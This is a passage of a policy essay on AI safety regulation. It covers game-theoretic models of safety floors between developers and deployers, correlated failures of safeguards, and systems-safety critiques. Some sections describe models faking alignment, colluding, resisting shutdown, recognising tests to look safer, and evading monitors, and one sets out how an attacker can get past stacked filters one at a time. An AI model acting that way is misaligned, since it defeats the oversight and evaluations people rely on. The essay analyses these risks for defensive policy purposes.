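Markets protect people best when the customer suffers the harm and can see where it came from. The women in Grok's fake images had not necessarily bought anything from xAI, and Hugging Face was not hurt as a customer of OpenAI. A teenager may prefer the chatbot that flatters him most. In such cases, a company can respond quickly to its customers and still make them or other people less safe.

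### Measure first or legislate first?

Even if every premise were true, it would not follow that countries must build all three layers at once. A law may eventually need good measurements without needing them on the day it passes. Legislators therefore have to choose an order, and they risk either acting on poor evidence or waiting for better evidence that comes only after harm has occurred.

Britain's government has chosen to wait, saying it will legislate where needed, but "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). Schwab and colleagues found that governments in Japan, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere have likewise built up their ability to test models and put off imposing duties on developers.

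This order makes sense because tests written into a law soon become outdated, and testers need practice before anyone relies on them. Another proposal, which Ansari attributes to O'Keefe and Frazier, would delay some rules until AI could automate compliance and bring its cost down to an acceptable level. This would spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but a cheap way to comply may never appear if no law gives anyone a reason to develop it.

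Waiting for evidence can also become circular. Compulsory incident reporting, one of the ten gaps, would help to collect the evidence the government is waiting for. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers whether reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Parliament could ask these questions because OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily.

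Delays in passing laws matter more when the technology is improving quickly. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. If a bill took two years to pass and the doubling continued, models would be completing tasks about 28 times as long by the time it became law.

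The best order depends on what a law requires. Officials do not need a science of AI safety to make a company report incidents, give testers access to a model or protect employees who speak up. Legislators can impose these duties now, as California did for incident reports and whistleblowers in SB 53, and use what they learn to set limits on risk later. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Britain could create the power to compel access first, since it already has a testing institute able to use it, and add detailed conditions for release as the tests improve.

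The same reasoning applies to technology that does not exist yet. A legal deadline might bring the sealed hardware to market in a few years, because companies already have most of what they need to build it. Ansari expects hardware certificates attached to each of a model's answers to need another five to ten years of research, so a deadline would achieve little there, and governments would do better to fund the research.

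## How a rule on one company changes the effort of another

A legislature that imposes a safety duty must choose which company has to carry it out. Suppose a small medical company sells software that uses a large developer's general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. A law could make the developer train and test the model more carefully, or it could make the medical company check the summaries. Either rule can change what both companies do, because each bases its safety spending partly on what it expects the other to do.

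### Regulating the model or its uses

Supporters of regulating models argue that a safeguard added in training reduces risk in every product that uses the model and makes deliberate misuse harder. Critics answer that limits on models hold back useful products, research and competition while preventing little harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, presents both sides and finds many of the critics' points compelling.

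Neither company knows enough to do all the safety work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users best understand how they will use an AI system, but may not know about weaknesses that companies earlier in the chain have found. For example, the medical company knows which abbreviations its doctors use, but can't easily tell which flaws it has inherited from the developer.

MacCarthy and Beier point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) that the incidents of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, not commercial use. This strengthened the case for rules on developers. But a law that covered only models would not cover a companion app that lets a fourteen-year-old enter a false date of birth.

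Curl and Rozenshtein suggest giving the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This works well for the false date of birth, which the app's maker can deal with alone. It helps less when two companies each control part of the solution, as they often do with general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using constraints across the wider network of companies.

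The Knight Institute essay proposes a way to choose where to intervene. It starts with the harms people actually suffer, as distinct from hazards, which are possibilities of harm. Policymakers would map the people, organisations and technology that contribute to a harm, then look for the best places to act, which can include datasets, models, organisational processes and professional training. For the teenager in distress, engineers could train a model that flatters users less, the chatbot company could change who reviews worrying conversations, and therapists could learn to ask about chatbots.

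According to the essay, a company can reduce the hazard in its own component without reducing the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the focus on broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but crumbling infrastructure and weakened public services had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends that companies deploying AI address the risks of their particular uses rather than large-scale systemic risks, and that outside experts help decide where to intervene.

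This approach is good for finding neglected remedies. It does not predict how one company will respond when a law makes another do more.

### A game between two companies

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game to model how a safety rule on one company changes the effort of another. A developer first chooses how safe to make its model. A downstream company then decides how much safer to make the finished product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the downstream company or both.

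The following example is an illustration built on the paper's equations, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It leaves out performance, which the paper also considers. Let b₀ be the safety of the developer's model and b₁ the safety of the finished product. Revenue is 2 × b₁, because customers pay more for a safer product, and each company gets half. Each company's costs are half the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are therefore:

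- Developer: b₁ − 0.5 × b₀²
- Downstream company: b₁ − 0.5 × (b₁ − b₀)²

**No rule.** The downstream company moves last, so its decision comes first in the calculation. Each extra unit of safety earns it 1, and the cost per unit of adding a little more equals the amount it has already added. It therefore adds 1, so b₁ = b₀ + 1. The developer foresees this, so its profit is b₀ + 1 − 0.5 × b₀², which is highest when b₀ is 1. The finished product has a safety of 2, and each company earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

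A safety floor of 1.8 on the downstream company alone lowers safety from 2 to 1.8, even though the product already exceeded the floor. The developer knows that its customer must reach 1.8 even without its help. If the developer does nothing, the downstream company has to add the full 1.8, which costs 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62 and leaves a profit of 0.18. That is still better than leaving the market. The developer then earns 1.8 at no cost, more than its previous 1.5, so it does nothing.

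With floors of 1.2 on the developer and 2.4 on the finished product, each company adds 1.2, at a cost of 0.5 × 1.2² = 0.72, and earns 2.4 − 0.72 = 1.68. The product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without a rule.

They could not easily reach this result by promising each other that they would do more. If the developer built its model to 1.2, the downstream company could break its promise, add only 1 and earn 1.7 instead of 1.68. The developer would then earn 1.48, less than the 1.5 it gets without an agreement. The law makes the promises believable, which is why Laufer and colleagues call it a commitment device.

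The same equations give the results of several other rules:

| Rule | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 on the downstream company | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 2.4 on the downstream company | 0.21 | 2.4 | 2.38 | 0 |
| 1.2 on the developer | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.48 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1.8 on the product | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.68 | 0.96 |
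| 1.2 on the developer, 2.4 on the product | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

A strict floor on the downstream company does raise safety. The developer then contributes just enough to keep its customer from quitting, and takes all the profit. Regulating both companies can also backfire if both floors are too low, as with the pair of 0.5 and 1.8. A legislature might follow the Knight Institute's advice to make deployers handle the risks of their uses. If it set a low standard for deployers and required nothing of developers, it would risk creating the rule in the table's second row.

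### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak floor on the downstream company will backfire whenever costs follow this squared form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. A floor is weak if it is no higher than the safety the market would reach by itself. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

Performance, the second attribute, is how well the product does its job. Safety work can lower the cost of improving performance, leave it unchanged or raise it. Backfiring occurs in the first two cases, and in the third if the increase stays within a limit. Beyond that limit, a company may put all its money into performance, and a developer that spends nothing on safety cannot reduce that spending.

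The paper also proves that floors slightly above what each company would choose can make both better off. The proof excludes some cases where safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, because the market may already reward companies for improving them together.

A floor can backfire even when the companies negotiate how to split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with different floors and splits, and some floors backfired under all three of the standard bargaining rules they tested. These rules chose the split that maximised the companies' combined profit, the product of their profits, or the smaller of their profits.

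These results show that a rule can backfire in many markets, but not that this is common or that the effect is large. Laufer and colleagues leave the size of the effect to future research. In the example, only downstream floors between 1.5 and 2 backfire. If the developer received a quarter of the revenue instead of half, the range would shrink to between 1.75 and 2, because the developer would do less safety work to begin with and would gain less by stopping.

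### Why a later model disagrees

In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), minimum safety requirements for downstream companies do not backfire. One developer sells AI access to several competing downstream companies. Accidents cost the downstream companies money, and both they and the developer can pay for extra training data to make accidents rarer. A weak requirement changes nothing. A stricter one raises safety without making the developer do less, although a very strict one may lead companies to avoid using AI.

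Tsoy attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of bargaining seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate the fee after the developer has done its safety work. If the developer does less, its customers must spend more, so it gets a lower fee. In the simulations by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests, so the developer keeps its share however little it contributes.

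The rule in the earlier example no longer backfires if the companies negotiate a flat fee once the developer has finished and divide the gain from working together equally. The downstream company then keeps all the revenue from any further safety work, so it adds 2 instead of 1. Without a rule, the developer still chooses 1, final safety is 3 and the developer earns 1.5. If the law sets a floor of 2.8 on the downstream company and the developer does nothing, the downstream company spends 3.92 to earn 5.6. The developer gets half of the remaining 1.68, or 0.84. This is less than 1.5, so it has no reason to stop its safety work.

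Real contracts probably fall between the two models. A large hospital group can negotiate with a developer over safety, but a start-up usually pays the listed price, which does not automatically fall when the developer cuts its testing. Weak downstream rules are therefore more likely to backfire where customers are small and have little choice of supplier.

Rules on developers face a different problem in Tsoy's model, where downstream companies aim for a certain total amount of safety work and do less themselves if the developer does more. Suppose, with invented figures, that they want the equivalent of 100 units of training data, of which the developer supplies 40. If a law makes the developer supply 70, they will cut their own contribution from 60 to 30, and the product will be no safer. Only a legal minimum above 100 would make it safer. A minimum of 70 could still save money, because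 the developer's work serves all its customers at once.

### Testing the assumptions

Both models measure safety as a single number, so one company's work can replace another's. Real safeguards are less interchangeable. If a developer stops removing hazardous biology from its training data, a homework app can filter the AI model's answers but cannot easily remove what the AI model has learned. A developer has less to gain by cutting safety work that its customers cannot replace, at least if the law tests for the danger that work addresses. If the law tested only whether the app answered homework questions correctly, the developer would be free to leave hazardous biology in the training data.

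Laufer and colleagues also assume that the downstream company can add safety but never reduce it, though they acknowledge in a footnote that adapting a model to improve its performance can damage its safeguards. The medical company might retrain a model on clinical notes and accidentally make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A safety floor that applies only to the developer could then fail, because the finished product might be less safe than the model that passed the test.

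The parts of a product can also interact badly. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current evaluations cover models or finished applications but not the components in between. A model that summarises medical notes accurately could still produce a dangerous summary if a search tool gave it another patient's records. Adding up each company's safety work would not reveal this problem.

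Both models also assume, for convenience, that enforcement is perfect. In the example with the 1.8 floor, once the developer has stopped its safety work, the downstream company earns 0.18 if it complies. If it ignores the law and adds only 1, it earns 0.5, so it will cheat unless the expected penalty exceeds 0.32. If it cheats, final safety will be 1, half of what the market would have provided without the law. A developer that expected such cheating would keep working, because it would earn only 1 by stopping. The worst result therefore occurs when the developer expects officials to enforce the rule but the downstream company knows it can ignore it. This mismatch is plausible because officials would have to check many small companies.

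Competition between developers could keep a rule from backfiring. Under the 1.8 floor, a rival that offered a model with a safety of 1 would let the downstream company earn 1.5 instead of 0.18. The rival would also earn 1.5, so it would have reason to make the offer. But this works only if customers can tell which model is safer, and developers may know about weaknesses that their customers do not. Neither paper fully analyzes competition among several developers.

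### Evidence from practice

No published study appears to have measured a developer doing less because a law made its customers do more. Laufer and colleagues call an empirical comparison of the different approaches "prohibitive". In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer also acknowledges that the model does not measure any existing law. Laufer compares the problem to a food-safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of large suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. But a restaurant can also change suppliers after a bad delivery, and the original game leaves out that kind of pressure.

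Economists who study accident law have long worried that if several parties can reduce a harm and one of them faces no liability, that party will tend to invest too little in prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this reasoning to AI. For example, the person who approves an agent's final action may be liable, while the designer of the memory system that caused the mistake is not. This reasoning supports letting victims sue both developers and downstream companies when both could have prevented the harm, as Megan Garcia tried to do with Google and Character Technologies.

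The evidence is clearer that a rule on a developer can affect everyone who depends on it. When the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company temporarily withdrew them for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Laufer's article. Downstream companies therefore lost access because of a rule that did not apply to them, but this case does not show whether such rules change how much companies spend on safety.

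Laufer concludes that it is a mistake to ask which single company is best placed to prevent a harm. That goes too far for simple problems such as a missing age check, which the app's maker can fix whatever the developer does. The conclusion applies better to the medical software. A legislature could require the developer to disclose known weaknesses and the medical company to test the finished product on realistic notes, since neither company could easily do the other's work.

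Europe may soon provide a better test of the theory. The EU and California already place duties on developers, but the EU's duties for hiring software do not start until December 2027. Researchers could test general-purpose models for bias in hiring before and after that date. If the models became more biased while the finished hiring products met the new standard, developers might be leaving the work of reducing bias to their customers. Models will also change for many other reasons, so researchers would need to track bias in tasks that the new duties do not cover.

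## Whether the layers back each other up or fail together

If a developer does less safety work because its customers must do more, the public is left with one safeguard where there seemed to be two. Even when the developer and its customers both do their share, how well the public is protected depends on whether their safeguards fail in the same situations.

### Independent failures, common causes and chains

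Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent the harm. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a common cause, a single condition that defeats all three safeguards at once, accounts for 5 of those 10 percentage points. The chance that all three fail is then c + (1 − c) × q³, where c is the chance of the common cause (0.05) and q is the chance that a safeguard fails for its own reasons when the common cause is absent (about 0.053). This is about 5 per cent, fifty times as high as before. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce it by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, whereas halving the chance of the common cause would roughly halve it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron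 Collider, warns that even a fairly small common cause can dominate the risk when separate failures are rare.

Safeguards can also form a chain, in which each works only if the others do. If each of three links works 90 per cent of the time, all three work about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), so the protection fails about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single safeguard.

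*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often programs fail together when checking an AI agent's actions before they run. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their mistakes had been independent. Yang also paired a judge with fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, more than either judge, but the pair missed only 1.3 per cent. Nobody was trying to get round the checks, so these figures apply to ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate attacks.

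In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in their failures. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, checking one company's model with another's will provide less protection than it seems to.

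### Backups and links

If law, governance mechanisms and design need each other, they cannot also be independent backups. For example, an audit that has no force without a law cannot protect anyone when that law fails.

A safeguard may need another layer to create it, though, and then work without that layer. For example, a legal duty might lead a developer to remove virology from a model's training data. The trained model would still lack that knowledge even if officials stopped enforcing the duty. A filter on the model's answers is less secure, because the company has to keep running it and can loosen it within weeks.

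| Arrangement | Backups or links? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model's refusals and a DNA supplier's screening | Backups | Either can stop someone seeking a pathogen, and different companies run them |
| Refusals and a filter from the same developer | Partial backups | Either can block an answer, but the same weak test may miss flaws in both |
| An age check and a system that detects crises | Mostly backups | A teenager who gives a false age can still get help in a crisis |
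| The threat of damages and an outside audit | Partial backups | A company may fear a lawsuit even if its auditor finds nothing, but both often rely on its records |
| An incident report, a shutdown order and a working off-switch | Links | Officials cannot halt something they have not heard about, and an order needs a way to take effect |
| A legal duty, a test and a filter setting | Links | Engineers who rely on a bad test will choose a bad setting |

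Safeguards meant to back each other up can depend on the same step, which makes them more likely to fail together. Suppose there are two ways to prevent a harm, each needing three steps to work, and each step works 90 per cent of the time. If the two share no steps, both fail about 7 per cent of the time. If both begin with the same test by the developer, that rises to about 13 per cent. Using an independent test for one of them would bring it back to 7 per cent without any new law or filter.

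### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses within the design layer. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. In the second case, a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time would be more reliable than all ten.

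They considered seven techniques for making powerful AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' aims.
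- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply what they learned in safety training in dangerous ways elsewhere.

For each of the 49 combinations of technique and condition, Dung and Mai asked whether the technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. They relied on published research and reasoning about how each technique works, and ran no experiments.

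| Technique | How it is meant to work | What may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers | Extreme capability, pretence, wider misbehaviour, hard-to-judge work, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
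| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | The same list as AI feedback, except pretence; cost is uncertain |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter internal signals linked to ideas such as honesty | Pretence, bad generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, pretence, collusion, bad generalisation |
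| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, extreme capability, possibly collusion |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share five weaknesses, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also favour Scientist AI, but they expect private companies to avoid it because of the cost, so they suggest public funding.

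The analysis is useful for finding gaps, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability of disaster. Two techniques that share a weakness will not necessarily fail on the same occasion, and a yes-or-no score does not distinguish a likely failure from a remote one. The scores are also open to dispute. Dung and Mai conclude that iterated amplification and Scientist AI have the fewest weaknesses, but their written analysis finds fewer in representation engineering than in iterated amplification. Some of the techniques may not combine at all, because debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment together, whereas companies now train most of the abilities first.

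Dung and Mai call their work exploratory. They left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so their results cannot show whether an audit or a law would fail under the same conditions as the techniques they studied.

### Common causes across the layers

Some conditions could weaken law, governance mechanisms and design at once.

| Common cause | Legal layer | Governance mechanisms | Design layer |
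|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's tests miss a danger | Officials receive a reassuring report | An auditor who checks only documents agrees with it | Engineers see no need for a safeguard |
| Commercial pressure | Companies lobby for weaker duties | Managers overrule safety staff, and auditors try to keep their customers | Teams shorten tests or loosen filters |
| Rapid gains in capability | Thresholds and standards become outdated | Risk reports describe an older model | Safeguards face abilities that nobody planned for |
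| Models recognise tests | Officials overestimate compliance | Outside testers are misled too | Engineers mistake good behaviour in tests for good behaviour in use |

The developer's own tests are probably the most important thing the layers all depend on. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry, and Bengio and colleagues note that governments and companies both rely partly on them when deciding on releases. If a test underestimates how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer may leave out a filter, publish the low estimate as the law requires, and give it to an auditor, which would carry the same error into three apparently separate checks.

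An outside tester can correct a careless test, but may not help if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 raised the possibility of being tested in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The paper also discusses OpenAI training that reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

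*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. In hazardous tasks where researchers could read the model's reasoning, the model seemed to suspect a test in 19 per cent of episodes that called for a single answer and 6 per cent of those in which it acted step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it did not. The two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. This is a correlation, and in one episode a model guessed that it was in a simulated test but carried out the risky task anyway. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, tests will make models look safer than they are, whoever runs them.

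Commercial pressure can also undo many safeguards at once, as it did at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India. In December 1984 a leak of toxic gas there killed at least 2,000 people. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a temperature alarm, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it and water sprays to bring it down. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) recounts how managers turned off the refrigeration to save money, then raised the alarm's threshold from 11 to 20 °C because they were storing the chemical at nearly 20 °C. The scrubber and flare tower were not working, and both were too small for such a leak anyway. The water sprays reached only 40 to 50 feet, too low to reach the gas escaping at 108 feet.

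The company's auditors had warned about several of these problems two years earlier, but nobody made sure the plant fixed them. A year before the leak, the engineer managing the unit resigned over falling safety standards. The company also cut maintenance and operating staff by half. Anyone who had multiplied the failure rates of the five devices would have badly underestimated the danger, because the same financial pressure affected the equipment, the people who maintained it and the response to warnings.

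AI companies face similar pressure when they race to release models. A safety framework, an internal auditor and a filter may all depend on whether the same executives will accept a delay. Publicly funded testers and courts are less exposed to that pressure, so they make better backups if they can get the evidence they need.

METR judges the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their abilities are limited. A sudden gain in capability would remove that reason and make the existing tests and legal thresholds outdated at the same time, even if the company were honest and patient.

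### An adversary who looks for gaps

Multiplying probabilities makes sense for accidents, but an intelligent adversary chooses where to attack. Suppose three filters each let through one attack in ten. If an attacker can't tell which filter blocked an attempt, getting past all three by luck would take about 1,000 tries on average. If the system reveals which filter caught each attempt, the attacker may be able to get past them one at a time, in about ten tries each, or 30 in total.

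Developers can make this harder by giving the same reply whichever filter blocks a request and by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. The person asking about pathogens could still avoid every filter by downloading an open model, though a DNA supplier's screening might still stop them. Against a government's hackers, one very strong barrier may protect better than several ordinary ones that the same skills can defeat.

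A capable model could itself be the adversary. If it learned how its developer's monitors worked, it could plan how to evade all of them, and it might have more time to study them than any human attacker.

This objection weakens the case for adding more barriers of the same kind, but imperfect barriers are still useful. Each one slows the attacker, and a failed attempt may alert someone. The objection also applies less to the teenager's case, because the teenager is not searching for weaknesses in the crisis system.

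### The systems-safety critique

Systems safety, a branch of engineering, studies how accidents arise from a whole organisation and its technology. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI. They criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, and argue that safe components do not guarantee a safe system.

An accident can happen even when every component works. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs unfolded correctly during the descent, but the movement produced a false signal. The software, correctly following its instructions, took the signal for a landing and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. A chatbot could fail in a similar way if its memory, warm tone and constant availability each passed a test but together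 kept a lonely teenager talking every night.

Extra safeguards can also cause accidents or encourage people to take risks. In 1966 a piece of metal added to a Michigan nuclear reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. In 1986 managers judged it safe to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because it had a second rubber seal, but both seals failed and the shuttle exploded. An AI company could similarly use an added filter to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

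Dulac and colleagues rank backups and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or makes it much less likely, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Applied to AI, this approach would not depend on a filter recognising danger in time. A developer could leave hazardous biology out of the training data, an engineer could build an agent with no permission to delete a database, and a company could build a companion app that doesn't offer romantic role-play to minors.

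Inherently safe design is harder for a general-purpose model than for a chemical plant, because a model's dangerous abilities are often the ones that make it useful. Dung and Mai's analysis points to the same trade-off, since Scientist AI tries to remove the source of danger but has a high safety tax. Developers should probably remove a hazard when they would lose little by it, and use backup safeguards for dangerous abilities that are too valuable to give up.

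### Leveson's control hierarchy

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposes a model that treats safety as a problem of control instead of counting barriers. Its levels run from regulators and company boards down to staff and equipment. Each level gives instructions to the one below and receives information back. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* explains that accidents follow when that information is missing or people ignore it, or when the people in charge have a false picture of what is happening.

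On this view, the layers of AI safety mostly pass instructions and information to one another. Laws set requirements for companies, companies instruct engineers, and engineers constrain models. Audits and incident reports carry information back up. The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in California's reporting rules. That gap interrupted the upward flow of information, which a new filter could not have fixed.

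Kroll and colleagues favour using Leveson's method on AI but acknowledge it may need changes, because engineers train a model on examples instead of specifying each of its behaviours. They also warn that people could mistake a detailed analysis for proof of safety. They are concerned with present harms and reject the focus on hypothetical future disasters. Still, missing information and commercial haste could make either kind of harm more likely.

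Defenders of the Swiss cheese model think its critics have caricatured it. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that the fuller version of Reason's diagram traces the holes to workplace and organisational conditions. Hopkins agrees that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says this is not a flaw in the model. Major accidents usually happen because barriers that should have been in place were not. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, also conclude that the model is still relevant despite complaints that it is simplistic.

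The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both would blame Bhopal on the way the company ran the plant. The Swiss cheese model is a good reminder to ask why each barrier failed, but it is misleading when someone uses it to multiply failure rates without checking what the barriers have in common.

### Making failures less likely to coincide

One remedy is to use different kinds of evidence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protective systems that measure different things and use different technologies, signal paths or power supplies. Suppose a developer concludes from a written test that its model gives novices little help with biology. A second written test would have many of the same weaknesses. A supervised laboratory trial with novices, a search of real conversations, and reports from DNA suppliers would be more likely to reveal a mistake.

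Safeguards of different kinds are also less likely to fail together. Yang found that pairing an AI judge with fixed rules worked better than pairing it with another AI judge, although the rules missed more when used alone. Dung and Mai similarly think research funding should often favour a less reliable technique if it has different weaknesses. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, in case models develop a problem such as resisting shutdown.

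To resist commercial pressure, managers need to make commitments before they know what delay will cost. Kroll and colleagues cite the engineers who keep large internet services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that "error budget", new features have to wait. Leaders can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. An AI developer could likewise decide before a test which result would delay a release. But internet companies have a business interest in avoiding downtime. Where safety conflicts with profit, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment must come from outside, for example through regulation.

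Layered safeguards can prevent a catastrophe even when a single accident disables most of them. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of the bombs began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, but the last one, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation.

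The amount of protection needed depends on the harm. In the example with a common cause, three safeguards cut the chance of failure from 10 to 5 per cent. That would be a substantial gain for a system that detects teenagers in crisis, and a company should take it while looking for something better. But a 5 per cent chance of helping to start a pandemic would be far too high. Dung and Mai argue that if safety techniques share many weaknesses, companies should be more cautious about developing and releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe.

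### Harms without a single failure

Backups work best against a harm that someone can block at a particular moment. Bengio and colleagues caution that defence in depth may be less effective against systemic risks, meaning broad effects on society. They had warned more strongly in their January 2025 report, calling such methods "not generally sufficient" for complex systemic risks.

Suppose a million teenagers each spend an hour less with friends every week because a chatbot is easier company. No conversation breaks a rule or triggers a crisis alert, and an auditor finds that the product works as designed. Adding another filter would not help, because none of the existing ones has failed. To notice the change, researchers would have to follow teenagers for several years, including some who never use a chatbot.
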